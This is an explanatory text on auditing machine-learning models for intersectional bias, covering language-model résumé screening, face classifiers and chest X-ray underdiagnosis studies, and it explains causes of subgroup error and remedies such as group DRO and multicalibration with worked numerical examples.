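Audits of language models that screen résumés show that looking at the effects of gender and race separately can mislead. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, put different names on over 500 real résumés. They used three models that measure how similar two texts are, and selected the 10% of résumés most similar to each job description. Testing each model on nine occupations gave 27 tests for each comparison.

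White names did significantly better than Black ones in 85.1% of the tests, and male names did better than female ones in 51.9%. Black men fared worst, though these results might lead one to expect that Black women would, as Wilson explains in Science News Explores' *AI job-screening tools are very prejudiced, study finds*. The models preferred white men to Black men in all 27 tests, and Black women to Black men in 66.7%.

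These are counts of significant results and don't measure the size of the gaps, so they can't be used for an additive calculation. The preference for white names also depended on how common the names were. In the main tests, the white names were about 5.5 times as common as the Black ones, to match the American population. With equally common names, the models preferred Black names in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. Name frequency is less of a problem for the comparison between Black men and Black women, because their names were about equally common in the main tests.

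*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) randomised the résumés too, so that qualifications didn't depend on the name, and had a model score them from 0 to 100. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the researchers' summary of the later published version, covers about 361,000 résumés and five models. Compared with white men, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored white women 0.223 points higher and Black men 0.303 points lower. If these differences simply added up, Black women would score 0.080 points below white men. They actually scored 0.379 points above white men, so the interaction is 0.459 points.

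Averaged over men and women, the racial gap is about 0.07 points, so an audit of race alone would have found almost no difference. Even small differences on a 100-point scale matter near a cutoff. VoxDev estimates that, with a passing score of 80, Black men are 1.4 percentage points less likely to advance than white men, and Black women are 1.7 points more likely. The summary reports that most of the five models scored Black men lower than white men, and all five scored women higher.

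*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 13 models, and ten favoured women, by up to 5.8 percentage points. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men, by 1.9 points, the opposite of its preference in the earlier study. The 2026 audit measured "yes" decisions rather than scores, and the conflicting results suggest that bias can depend on the task as much as on the model. The audit reports race and gender separately, so a pattern specific to Black men can't be detected from its figures.

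*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) did test for an interaction and found none. Six models played job seekers and rated their interest in job advertisements. When the advertisements used subtly exclusionary language, Black women averaged 6.80 out of 10 and Black men 6.78, the lowest scores of any race. This doesn't contradict the résumé studies, because they measured selection rather than interest, but it shows that race and gender don't interact in every hiring task.

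Several studies do not establish whether Black men receive a penalty or everyone else receives a bonus. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) addresses this by comparing each named résumé with an identical one without a name. Some models scored the named résumés lower and others scored them higher, and one version of DeepSeek raised scores only for female names on a human resources résumé. A nameless control is easy to add and provides a baseline, which a table of the four race and gender groups lacks.

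These audits all measure selection or scores rather than accuracy. A model that scores identical résumés differently because of the name is clearly flawed, but the audits don't establish which candidates would have done the job well. They therefore can't show whether the models reject qualified Black men more often than qualified Black women.

### What an interaction changes

An additive gap can do as much harm as an interaction. If IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women had been exactly the predicted 18.8%, the product would still have mislabelled about 51 of 271 women, compared with one of 385 lighter-skinned men. An auditor should never drop a subgroup from the report because its gap is merely additive. A statistically clear interaction can also be very small, such as a quarter of a point on an anxiety questionnaire.

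The interaction matters most when the auditor looks for a cause. If the effects of skin tone and gender add, the causes of errors for darker-skinned men and lighter-skinned women may also explain the errors for darker-skinned women, and a developer can work on each problem separately. That approach would have failed for Face++, which mislabelled only 0.7% of darker-skinned men. Its developers would have had to look for something that specifically affected darker-skinned women, such as too few photographs of them in the training data.

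## Causes of high error in a subgroup and how to tell them apart

Different causes can produce the same high error rate in a subgroup, and they need different fixes. For example, adding more photographs of older women won't help much if the problem is a badly placed decision threshold. The table lists five common causes, and a subgroup can have more than one.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Test |
|---|---|---|
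| Few training examples | The model's rule for the subgroup depends on a handful of people | Vary the number of training examples from the subgroup and watch its error |
| A different relation between inputs and answer | One shared rule fits the majority and misfits the subgroup | Train a model on the subgroup alone, or a more flexible shared model |
| Less informative inputs | The recorded facts or pixels don't separate the cases | Compare people with equally good inputs, or degrade good inputs on purpose |
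| Wrong or inconsistent labels | The model learns mistakes, or the test counts right answers as wrong | Have experts relabel a random sample from each subgroup |
| One threshold, shifted scores | Scores run higher or lower in the subgroup, so more of them land on the wrong side | Recalculate the errors with a threshold chosen for the subgroup |

It makes sense to start with the threshold and label checks because they don't require retraining the model. Researchers mostly blame the data. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review, found that 38% of the sources of bias reported in medical studies concerned who was in the data and 19% concerned labels. According to the review, these figures measure how often studies mention a cause, not how much error it produces.

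### How scarcity compounds

If 10% of the people in a training set are over 65, 10% have dark skin, and the two attributes are unrelated, then 10% × 10% = 1% are in both groups. A set of 100,000 photographs would have 10,000 of each group but only 1,000 of people in both. Adding a third unrelated attribute that 10% of people have would leave 100 photographs of people with all three.

Training normally minimises the average error, so a small subgroup has little influence on the model. A subgroup with 1% of the examples and an error rate of 30% adds only 0.3 percentage points to the overall error rate.

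The first check is to count the subgroup's training examples, but an outside auditor often can't do this. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary on medical AI, reports that fewer than 30% of authorised devices disclosed the demographic make-up of their training data. A low count is a reason to suspect that too little data caused the error, but it isn't proof, because some small groups are easy to predict.

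### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's error rate into three parts:

error rate = noise + bias + variance.

Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make from the recorded information. Variance is the error that comes from which people happened to be in the training set. Bias, which here doesn't mean prejudice, is the error that comes from the type of model and would remain even if you averaged its predictions over many training sets.

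Suppose nine in ten older women with a certain medical record recover. The best prediction is "recovers", which is wrong 10% of the time, so the noise is 10%. A developer trains ten models on ten different samples of patients, and eight predict "recovers". The majority agrees with the best prediction, so the bias is zero, and two models in ten disagree with the majority, so the variance is 20%. The average error rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 26%. (It isn't 30% because the two stray models are sometimes right by luck. For right-or-wrong errors, the exact formula multiplies the noise by 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. It also subtracts the variance wherever the majority is wrong.)

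With enough data, all ten models would predict "recovers" and the error would fall to 10%. Getting below that takes new facts about the patients.

Having too little data on a subgroup mainly increases variance. A shared rule that fits the subgroup poorly increases bias, and blurred photographs or random labelling mistakes increase noise. Dividing error into these three parts does not account for systematic labelling mistakes, because the recorded labels are assumed to be correct.

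An auditor can estimate variance by retraining the model on random resamples of the training data and counting how often the predictions change. Noise and bias are much harder to estimate because, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out, both depend on the best possible classifier, which is usually unknown. Comparing two models on the same people avoids part of this problem, since the noise is the same for both and cancels in the difference between their errors.

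### Learning curves by subgroup

A learning curve plots error against the number of training examples. Chen and colleagues fit one for each group, with the formula

error = α × n^(−β) + δ,

where n is the number of training examples from the group. The first term shrinks as n grows. The constant δ is what remains with unlimited data, so it contains the noise and any lasting bias.

Suppose a model has an error rate of 25% for older women, and its training data includes 100 older women. The auditor retrains it twice, first with 25 of those women and then with 50, keeping everyone else in the data. Here are two invented outcomes, both with β = 0.5.

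| Older women in training | Error if δ = 5% | Error if δ = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 45% | 30% |
| 50 | 33% | 27% |
| 100 (today) | 25% | 25% |
| 400 (projected) | 15% | 22.5% |
| 1,600 (projected) | 10% | 21% |

In the left column, recruiting 300 more older women would remove two fifths of the errors. In the right column it would remove very few, and the money would be better spent on more informative inputs or a different model. Estimating the curves reliably also takes a large test set. With only 100 older women, an error rate of 25% has a confidence interval of about 17% to 35%, so it would be easy to mistake one column's pattern for the other's. Chen and colleagues caution that δ is hard to estimate while the first term still dominates.

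In a test on the Adult income data, the gap in false negative rates between women and men fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. Extrapolating the learning curves to unlimited data gave a predicted gap of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 in false positive rates. The false positive gap was already 8 points, so more of the same data would not reduce it.

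Researchers looked for clusters of people where the gap in error between women and men was unusually wide. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54% of the women and 46% of the men. One possible explanation is that the census data predict female managers' pay less well than male managers' pay. If so, more detailed job categories would help.

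In a second test, on predicting deaths in intensive care, the model had its lowest error on Hispanic patients, although they were 3.4% of the data and white patients were 71%. Black and Hispanic patients died at similar rates, but the model's error rates for the two groups were very different. So neither a group's share of the data nor its death rate can fully explain the differences in error. All of these comparisons are between single-attribute groups, and Chen and colleagues leave intersectional ones to future work.

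### When one rule serves everybody

In an extreme hypothetical case, a high reading on a blood test indicates disease in 99% of patients but good health in the other 1%. A model that predicts disease from every high reading would be wrong about everyone in the small group, yet its overall error rate would be only 1%. Ten times as much data would not help if the model is too simple to learn a separate rule for each group, or if its inputs don't identify who belongs to the small group.

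Training a separate model on the subgroup can show whether the relation between inputs and outcome differs there. If the separate model has lower error than the shared one on new people from the subgroup, despite having far fewer examples, the relation very probably differs. A higher error doesn't rule out a difference, because the separate model may have had too little data. In preliminary tests, Chen and colleagues found that separate models raised the error for both groups, because neither model could learn from the other group's examples.

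### Inputs that carry less information

A blurred or underexposed photograph has lost detail that no model can recover. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* gives the example of software that detects eye disease from photographs of the retina. It caught 87% of cases in validation but 60–80% in public clinics in northern India, and in the worst setting it correctly identified only 14% of healthy patients as healthy. This was partly because the clinics used cameras that don't require dilating the pupil, which gave poorer images.

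*CIFA* includes image conditions in an audit of gender classifiers. It measures each photograph's brightness and sharpness, sorts both into low, medium and high, and crosses them with race and age. For CelebA, it uses existing labels such as "blurry" and "eyeglasses" instead. The table gives error rates for ResNet-50, a standard neural network, trained on each of three datasets.

| Dataset | Everyone | Worst single condition | Worst combination |
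|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 7.2% | 16.6% (low image quality) | 28.3% |
| UTKFace | 7.7% | 13.4% (very bright images) | 34.1% |
| CelebA | 1.1% | 10.7% (blurry) | 8.6% |

A newer type of network, a vision transformer, did better on the worst UTKFace combination (25.8%) but no better on the other two datasets.

Image conditions clearly matter, but the figures in the last column may be misleading. An error rate of 34.1% fits 15 mistakes among 44 people, which would give an interval of roughly 20% to 50%. It is also the worst of many combinations, so chance has probably inflated it. In the CelebA row, the worst combination has a lower error rate than blurry photographs overall, although some combination containing blurry photographs must do at least as badly as they do overall. *CIFA* probably either drops combinations below a minimum size or didn't cross blur with the other attributes, and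 in both cases the reported worst case isn't the real one.

*CIFA* also can't separate the effects of photo quality from those of a person's appearance. Brightness measured from pixels partly depends on skin tone, so a "dark image" group may include more dark-skinned people photographed in good light. To help identify the cause, an auditor can blur or darken good photographs of every subgroup by the same amount. If errors rise much faster in one subgroup, errors for that subgroup are more sensitive to poor photo quality. If the original gap persists among sharp, well-lit photographs, photo quality isn't the main cause.

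### Changing one feature of a face at a time

Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that darker skin was a proxy for face shape or gender presentation, and two later studies tested this by editing images of faces. Both studies came largely from IBM and Amazon, whose products the audits had criticised, but that doesn't invalidate the experiments.

Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, collected 1,204 portraits from the same six parliaments. The August 2018 version of IBM's classifier correctly classified 82.5% of the darker-skinned women and at least 98.5% of every other group. Digitally lightening the skin of 212 darker-skinned women, without changing anything else, corrected only 5 classifications with one editing method and 9 with another. Darkening the skin of 296 lighter-skinned women produced no new errors with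 one method and two with the other.

They concluded that skin tone by itself has a minimal effect. That is fair if the effect is measured as a share of all the women, but the classifier had made only about 35 mistakes on darker-skinned women, and lightening their skin corrected between a seventh and a quarter of them. The more realistic editing method also moved the average score slightly towards "female", by more than chance would explain. Skin tone therefore seems to be a minor cause of the errors.

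Hair length was the next possible cause. Most of the misclassified women had short hair, and short hair was more common among the darker-skinned women (72%) than the lighter-skinned women (46%).

| Error rate for women | Darker skin | Lighter skin |
|---|---|---|
| Short hair | 25% | 10% |
| Long hair | 8% | 0.5% |

Hair length matters in both columns, but a gap remains between darker- and lighter-skinned women with the same hair length. (The figures are rough, since they imply an error rate of about 5% for lighter-skinned women overall, while the paper elsewhere gives 1.5%.) Muthukumar and colleagues also trained classifiers on faces cropped to exclude the hair. One correctly classified 66% of darker-skinned women and 81% of lighter-skinned women. A gap can therefore arise without any information about hair, but this doesn't prove that IBM's classifier ignored hair.

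In one study, researchers searched for the smallest parts of a face that were enough for a classifier to label it "female". These were mainly the lips, eyes and cheeks, often with visible makeup. The researchers suggest that a classifier trained on celebrities learns how women of mostly European descent look when wearing makeup, and that this works poorly for others.

In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) used an image generator to produce 1,000 sets of eight faces, one for each combination of light or dark skin, short or longer hair, and male or female appearance. They held other features as constant as possible. Five people rated each face on each attribute, and the researchers used these ratings as the true labels, rather than the attributes the generator was meant to produce. After removing children, teenagers and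 unclear or fake-looking images, they had 5,335 faces.

They ran their own two classifiers on these synthetic faces and on a copy of the parliamentary portraits. On the portraits, both classifiers did much worse on darker-skinned women. On the synthetic faces, changing the skin tone made no consistent difference, while short hair raised the error for women. In a regression on all the attributes, facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age had clear effects on the error, and the effect of skin tone was negligible.

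The studies agree that skin tone isn't the main driver. Balakrishnan and colleagues blame much of the gap on hair, while Muthukumar and colleagues found a gap without it. I think these findings conflict less than they seem to. Synthetic faces matched on everything except skin tone are also matched on face shape, so the experiment removes the differences that Muthukumar and colleagues suspect. The generator was also trained on photos of mostly white faces, so it may not produce many faces typical of West African women.

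The editing also changed features it wasn't meant to. Lengthening a man's hair sometimes added a beard, and making a dark-skinned face female tended to add earrings, which could have helped the classifiers with the women they usually misclassify.

This fits Buolamwini and Gebru's suspicion. The error rates they reported for darker-skinned women are valid whatever the cause, but a developer who corrected only for skin tone would fix few of the mistakes.

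### Missed disease in chest X-rays

The best-known medical case involves labels and thresholds. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained neural networks on three American collections with 707,626 X-rays of 129,819 patients. The networks can output "no finding", meaning no disease. The underdiagnosis rate is the share of ill patients whom the model marks "no finding", and the overdiagnosis rate is the share of healthy patients whom it does not mark that way. The study used the same threshold for every patient.

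Only the Boston collection, MIMIC-CXR, recorded race and insurance. There, underdiagnosis was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in more than one of these groups. Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women, and the highest rates were for patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. Having few images of a group may have contributed, as patients under 20 made up 2.2% of the images, but the smallest combinations didn't consistently have the highest rates.

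Groups with more underdiagnosis had less overdiagnosis. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that noise alone would have raised both, so the models must be selectively misclassifying patients in these groups as healthy.

In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied that differences in age and disease prevalence, combined with a single threshold, would produce the same pattern. They reported the share of women labelled "no finding" in the Stanford collection.

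| | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 40 | 15% | 14% | 21% |
| Women over 40 | 7% | 9% | 9% |

A calculation shows how this could work. Suppose an X-ray looks fairly clear, so that it multiplies the odds of "no finding" by 5. For a Black woman over 40, the starting odds of "no finding" are 0.09 / 0.91, and the final probability is 33%. For a Black woman under 40, the starting odds are 0.21 / 0.79, and the final probability is 57%. With a threshold at 50%, the model classifies the younger woman as healthy and the older one as ill on the same evidence. It therefore misses more ill patients among young women and raises fewer false alarms. This requires the model to infer age from the image, which X-ray models do very well.

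Bernhardt and colleagues also objected to the labels. Software had extracted them from radiologists' reports, and on the Stanford data its "no finding" label scored only 0.76 out of 1 against radiologists' annotations. If doctors had missed disease more often in some groups, both the training and test labels would contain those errors. Suppose doctors recorded 20 of 100 ill patients as healthy. Scored against the doctors' labels, a model that correctly identified all 100 as ill would be marked wrong on 20, while a model that repeated the doctors' mistakes would get a perfect score.

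That makes the test unreliable, but it can't easily explain the result, because those 20 errors would count as overdiagnosis and these groups had less overdiagnosis than others. Prevalence looks like the better explanation, at least for age.

Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues (2022) raised a related objection in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*. Insurance type, for example, is confounded with age because Medicare mainly covers people over 65, so Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues left Medicare patients out of their comparison. A fairer test would compare patients of the same age and use labels that experts had checked. The study by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues still shows that the models missed more illness in some groups, and Bernhardt and colleagues don't claim that the models were fair. A missed diagnosis does the same harm whether it comes from a label or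 a threshold, but only the threshold is easy to change.

Newer models still have these gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a model trained on images and text together, and found that underdiagnosis rates differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Each group had more than 25,000 members, so small samples can't explain the difference.

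### Moving only the threshold

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, isolated the effect of the threshold by keeping a model's scores fixed. They replaced the usual thresholds for rare findings in chest X-rays with ones that favour the worst-served group, while requiring at least 5% of the alerts to be correct. These are the shares of rare findings that the model missed in the Boston data.

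| | Usual thresholds | New thresholds | Gap to all patients, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 86.6% | 74.1% | |
| Worst sex | 91.2% | 79.5% | 4.6 and 5.4 points |
| Worst age group | 98.3% | 87.3% | 11.7 and 13.2 points |
| Worst race | 94.5% | 88.0% | 7.9 and 13.9 points |
| Worst insurance group | 90.2% | 81.9% | 3.6 and 7.8 points |

Misses fell in every group, so the old thresholds were causing some of them. But the gaps between the worst groups and everyone else grew, so the old thresholds don't explain why those groups did worse. The new thresholds were still the same for all patients, so to test for shifted scores, an auditor would have to choose a threshold for each subgroup on one half of the data and check whether the gaps close on the other half.

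Along with the extra detections, the model's rare-disease alerts rose from 6 per 100 X-rays to 19. In a second collection, VinDr-CXR, misses fell much further, from 47% to 27%, but alerts rose from 5 per 100 to 39. The subgroup figures from that test are weak evidence because it had only 56 rare findings and 69% of its images had no recorded age.

A threshold problem can itself have another cause. In face recognition, according to NIST, having too few training images of a group can shift that group's scores. Changing the threshold then adjusts for the shift without addressing the shortage of images.

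### Why age needs separate attention

Age can involve all five causes at once. Wrinkles, looser skin and thinning hair change a face, so features that distinguish younger people from one another may be less reliable for older people. In medicine, older patients often have several illnesses, and the same record can fit more than one outcome. Older patients also have different disease rates, which shifts the scores.

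Older people are also scarce in many face datasets, because these draw heavily on celebrities and on photographs that people post online. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that women in these datasets tend to be younger than the men, so older women are scarcer than the overall age distribution suggests. If 5% of the faces are over 65 and 30% of those are women, older women make up 1.5% of the data. If a tenth of those women have dark skin, a dataset of 100,000 faces contains 150 older women with dark skin.

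The age groups with little data vary by source. Hospitals see mostly older patients, and in the Stanford X-ray dataset 16% of the images were of people over 80 and fewer than 1% were of people under 20. In the dataset from a US National Institutes of Health research hospital, which selects patients with the diseases it studies, only 1% of the images were of people over 80. This was also the only dataset in which men and people over 80 had the highest underdiagnosis rates, though it included so few patients over 80 that their high rate could be due to chance.

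On the synthetic faces, both classifiers tended to make fewer errors on young and middle-aged adults. The error gap between men and women was fairly steady across those ages but changed for children, teenagers and older people, so a correction developed on 30-year-olds may not work for 75-year-olds.

To tell whether high error among older women comes from ageing itself or from too few training examples, an auditor can plot their error against the number of older women in the training data. If the error keeps falling as more are added, scarcity is a large part of the problem. If it levels off well above the rate for younger women, the next things to check are the images, the labels and the threshold. Artificially ageing photographs is a less reliable test, because an image generator that has seen few old faces may draw them badly, and the classifier's errors could then come from the poor images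 rather than from age.

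## Reducing error across overlapping subgroups

The table gives a remedy to start with for each of the five common causes of high error.

| Cause | Remedy to try first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Few training examples | Collect more from the subgroup, or give the existing ones more weight | Extra weight brings in no new people |
| A different relation between inputs and answer | A more flexible model, or a separate rule for the subgroup | The subgroup needs enough examples to learn from |
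| Less informative inputs | Better cameras and lighting, or extra facts about each case | Does nothing for records already collected |
| Wrong labels | Experts relabel the training and test data | Slow and expensive |
| Shifted scores | Recalibrate the scores or move the threshold | Often swaps one type of error for the other |

### Lower error or equal error

Suppose a model's error rate is 8% for younger women and 20% for older women. If a developer randomly reverses one in seven of the model's answers for younger women, their error rate also rises to 20%. This closes the gap, but older women are no better off and younger women face two and a half times as many mistakes.

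A training method that only shrinks the gap between groups' error rates can do so by raising the low rate instead of lowering the high one. The alternative is to minimise the worst-case error and accept whatever gap remains. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, point out that this never leaves any group worse off than equalising error rates would. If a model gives every group an error rate of 15%, the model with the lowest worst-case error can't have a group above 15%, because the equal-error model would then have a lower worst case.

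That argument assumes the developer can find the best model, but it still seems a good reason to prioritize reducing worst-case error. The case for equal error across groups is stronger when people compete for the same jobs or loans, because more accurate decisions about one group can then harm another.

### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a penalty that grows as predictions get worse. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, instead looks for the model that minimises

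max over groups g of (average loss in group g).

1. Assign every training example to one group, using groups fixed in advance.
2. Give all groups equal weight.
3. After each batch of examples, multiply each group's weight by e^(η × its loss), where η sets the speed, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted loss, and go back to step 3.

If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 1.0, an update with η = 1 changes the weights to 31% and 69%. Training then focuses on the second group until another group has a higher loss.

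Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that this can fail completely with large neural networks. In one test, the model had to tell blond from dark hair in celebrity photographs. Crossing hair colour with gender gave four groups, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. The table gives error rates on new photographs.

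| | Ordinary training: everyone | Ordinary training: worst group | Group DRO: everyone | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 5.2% | 58.9% | 5.3% | 58.9% |
| Strong penalty on large coefficients | 4.2% | 62.2% | 6.5% | 13.3% |
| Training stopped early | 5.4% | 75.0% | 8.2% | 11.7% |

Under the usual settings, the network memorised the training images and made almost no errors on them in any group. Group DRO therefore had no high-error group to focus on, even though the network was wrong about most new photographs from the worst group. The other two rows use regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. The network could then no longer fit every group perfectly, so it mattered which group training favoured. Regularisation without group DRO raised the worst group's error.

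Even then, small groups remain a problem. In a similar test with bird photographs, accuracy in the smallest group, which had 56 training images, was 15.4 percentage points lower on test images than on training images, compared with only 1.0 point lower in the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a setting the developer tunes, so that training gives more weight to small groups.

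The main experiments had only four or six groups. With hundreds of cells, many would be smaller than that bird group. Group DRO can also keep prioritizing a group that no model can predict well. If blurred photographs have an unavoidable error rate of 30%, Group DRO keeps giving them more weight while another group stays at 25%, even if better training could bring the second group's error down to 10%.

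### Six remedies on the same faces

*CIFA* tested group DRO and five remedies based on reweighting, resampling and artificially varied lighting and blur. It compared each of the six with an untreated model on two types of network and three datasets, making 36 comparisons. The error rate of the worst combination fell in 20 of them, stayed the same in 6 and rose in 10. The table shows two of the remedies for one network, ResNet-50.

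| Dataset and remedy | Everyone | Worst combination | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, none | 7.7% | 34.1% | 26.4 |
| UTKFace, group DRO | 10.6% | 27.3% | 16.7 |
| UTKFace, group weights | 7.3% | 25.8% | 18.5 |
| FairFace, none | 7.2% | 28.3% | 21.0 |
| FairFace, group DRO | 10.0% | 29.0% | 19.0 |
| FairFace, group weights | 7.5% | 25.7% | 18.2 |

A developer who chose a method by its error gap would have chosen the wrong one. On FairFace, group DRO narrowed the gap but raised error both overall and for the worst combination. On UTKFace, it had the smallest gap, but simple group weights gave lower error on both measures.

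The group weights take little compute to apply. Each group's weight is proportional to one over the square root of its size, capped at three times the average weight. Before the cap, a person in a group of 100 counts ten times as much as a person in a group of 10,000.

These results are too uncertain to rank the remedies. *CIFA* trained each version with only one random seed. On UTKFace, the worst combination probably had about 44 people in the version without a remedy and about 31 in the version with group weights, so a few faces could change the order. The different sizes also suggest that the two versions had different worst combinations.

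### A game between a learner and an auditor

Group DRO needs a short list of groups. Kearns and colleagues designed their training method for collections too large to list, using the size-weighted violation and subgroup search that they also use for auditing. In the earlier audit example, the false positive rate was 20% overall and 50% for older women. Training would then go like this:

1. The learner trains an ordinary model.
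2. The auditor searches for the subgroup with the largest violation and finds older women.
3. The learner retrains with a higher cost for false positives among older women and a slightly lower cost for everyone else.
4. The auditor searches the new model, and the costs build up over the rounds until no violation exceeds the limit.

The result is a random mixture of the models from all the rounds, so two people with identical records can get different answers. Kearns and colleagues report that the method converged quickly on real data and could greatly reduce subgroup violations with little loss of accuracy.

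Step 3 lowers the penalty for mistakes about everyone else, which shows that the method is designed to produce equality. The method also depends on the auditor, because the game ends too soon if the search misses the worst subgroup.

### Exact limits for every subgroup

Němeček and colleagues also use mixed-integer optimisation, their exact method for searching subgroups, to train models. The training minimises a model's error, counting the true "yes" and true "no" cases equally, while keeping every subgroup's violation within a limit.

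Writing out that condition for each of 56 million subgroups would be impractical, so the solver adds conditions only as needed. It proposes a model, looks for a subgroup that breaks the limit, adds a condition for that subgroup and solves again. On five census datasets, it used at most 47 conditions, because a model that satisfies the few hardest conditions usually satisfies the rest.

They trained linear models on 10,000 people from each dataset and tested them on another 10,000, with a limit of 0.01 on four datasets and 0.005 on the fifth. Accuracy was modestly lower than for an unconstrained model, and on some datasets it hardly fell at all. The models met the limit almost exactly on the training data, while violations on the test data were slightly above it but mostly less than 1.5 times as large. Kearns and colleagues' GerryFair software was less reliable. On one dataset it had low accuracy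 and exceeded the limit even on the training data.

The solver had four hours for each small linear model, so the method is impractical for neural networks. The limit is also weighted by group size, so it is less strict for small groups, as in the audits.

### Correcting the predicted probabilities

A developer can also correct a model's outputs without changing the model. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) compared this approach with changing the training. Correcting outputs usually left smaller differences between groups, probably because it is an easier problem to solve, while changing the training could give higher accuracy.

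Two targets for output correction suit overlapping subgroups. **Multiaccuracy**, the subject of *Multiaccuracy* (2018), requires the average predicted probability in every subgroup of a chosen collection to match the observed frequency:

|average prediction in S − P(Y = 1 | S)| ≤ α for every subgroup S,

where α is the permitted error. **Multicalibration**, which *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced, requires a match at every level of prediction:

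|P(Y = 1 | S, prediction = v) − v| ≤ α for every subgroup S and every value v.

Suppose a model gives 100 older women a 20% chance of returning to hospital and another 100 a 60% chance, and 40 women in each set return. The average prediction and the observed frequency are both 40%, so the model is multiaccurate for older women. It isn't multicalibrated, because the predictions in each set differ from the observed frequency by 20 percentage points.

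The correction is a loop that runs on people the model wasn't trained on:

1. Sort the predictions into bins, such as 20% to 30%.
2. For each subgroup and bin with enough people, compare the average prediction with the observed frequency.
3. Take the largest difference and shift the predictions of the people concerned by that amount.
4. Write the shift down, and repeat until no difference exceeds α.

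The list from step 4 is part of the finished model. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) points out that the original pseudocode omits the list, and that the developer has to apply the same shifts, in the same order, to each new case.

As an example of one round, suppose 1,000 women have predictions between 20% and 30%, averaging 25%, and 250 of them return to hospital. The average prediction in this bin matches the actual return rate for women as a whole.

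| | Women | Average prediction | Returned | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 200 | 25% | 80 | 40% |
| Younger | 800 | 25% | 170 | 21.25% |
| All | 1,000 | 25% | 250 | 25% |

The loop finds a 15-point difference for older women and raises their predictions to an average of 40%. Only younger women remain in the bin, so the loop can now detect that their predictions are 3.75 points too high. A later round lowers those predictions if α is less than 3.75 points.

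The loop has to end because each shift reduces the average squared error of the predictions. For older women in this bin, the shift reduces it by 0.15² = 0.0225 per person. Squared error can't go below zero, so the number of shifts of at least a given size is limited.

Multicalibration doesn't directly lower the error rate. If the hospital follows up everyone with a predicted risk of 50% or more, raising these women's predicted risk from 25% to 40% changes no decisions. If the threshold is 30%, the hospital now follows up all 200 women. Instead of missing the 80 who needed help, it gives 120 unnecessary follow-ups, so the error rate rises from 40% to 60%. That can still be an improvement, because a 30% threshold only makes sense if missing a patient who needs help is more than twice as bad as an unnecessary follow-up.

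Tiny cells cause overfitting here too. Ten bins and 50 cells make 500 boxes, so 10,000 people would average 20 per box. If the true frequency is 25%, the observed frequency in a box of 20 would typically be off by about 10 percentage points by chance, and the loop would adjust the predictions to fit that noise. The original paper's guarantee doesn't cover groups below a minimum size.

### What multicalibration adds to ordinary training

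In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping subgroups. They compared these algorithms with ordinary training and with isotonic regression, an older method that fits one rising curve from scores to observed frequencies for everyone. The table shows the calibration error of the worst subgroup, which is roughly the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies, in percentage points.

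| Model and data | Ordinary training | Best multicalibration | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, medical survey | 8.6 | 7.6 | 8.9 |
| Random forest, medical survey | 8.3 | 10.1 | 8.4 |
| Naive Bayes, medical survey | 28.7 | 10.4 | 12.2 |
| Language model, online comments | 6.0 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Neural network, product reviews | 9.4 | 4.7 | 7.8 |

On tabular data, models that were well calibrated overall were usually well calibrated in subgroups too, and multicalibration added little. It helped badly calibrated models such as naive Bayes, but isotonic regression often helped nearly as much and has no settings to tune. Multicalibration helped most clearly on images and text, where it reduced the error of one model that detects cancer in tissue images from 7 points to 2.

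The naive Bayes result may be less impressive than it looks. On the medical survey, the original multicalibration algorithm gave the same calibration error (10.4 points) and accuracy (83.5%) for all six types of model, probably because the best setting used all the training data for the correction and left none for the underlying model. A neural network with ordinary training had lower calibration error and 86.4% accuracy.

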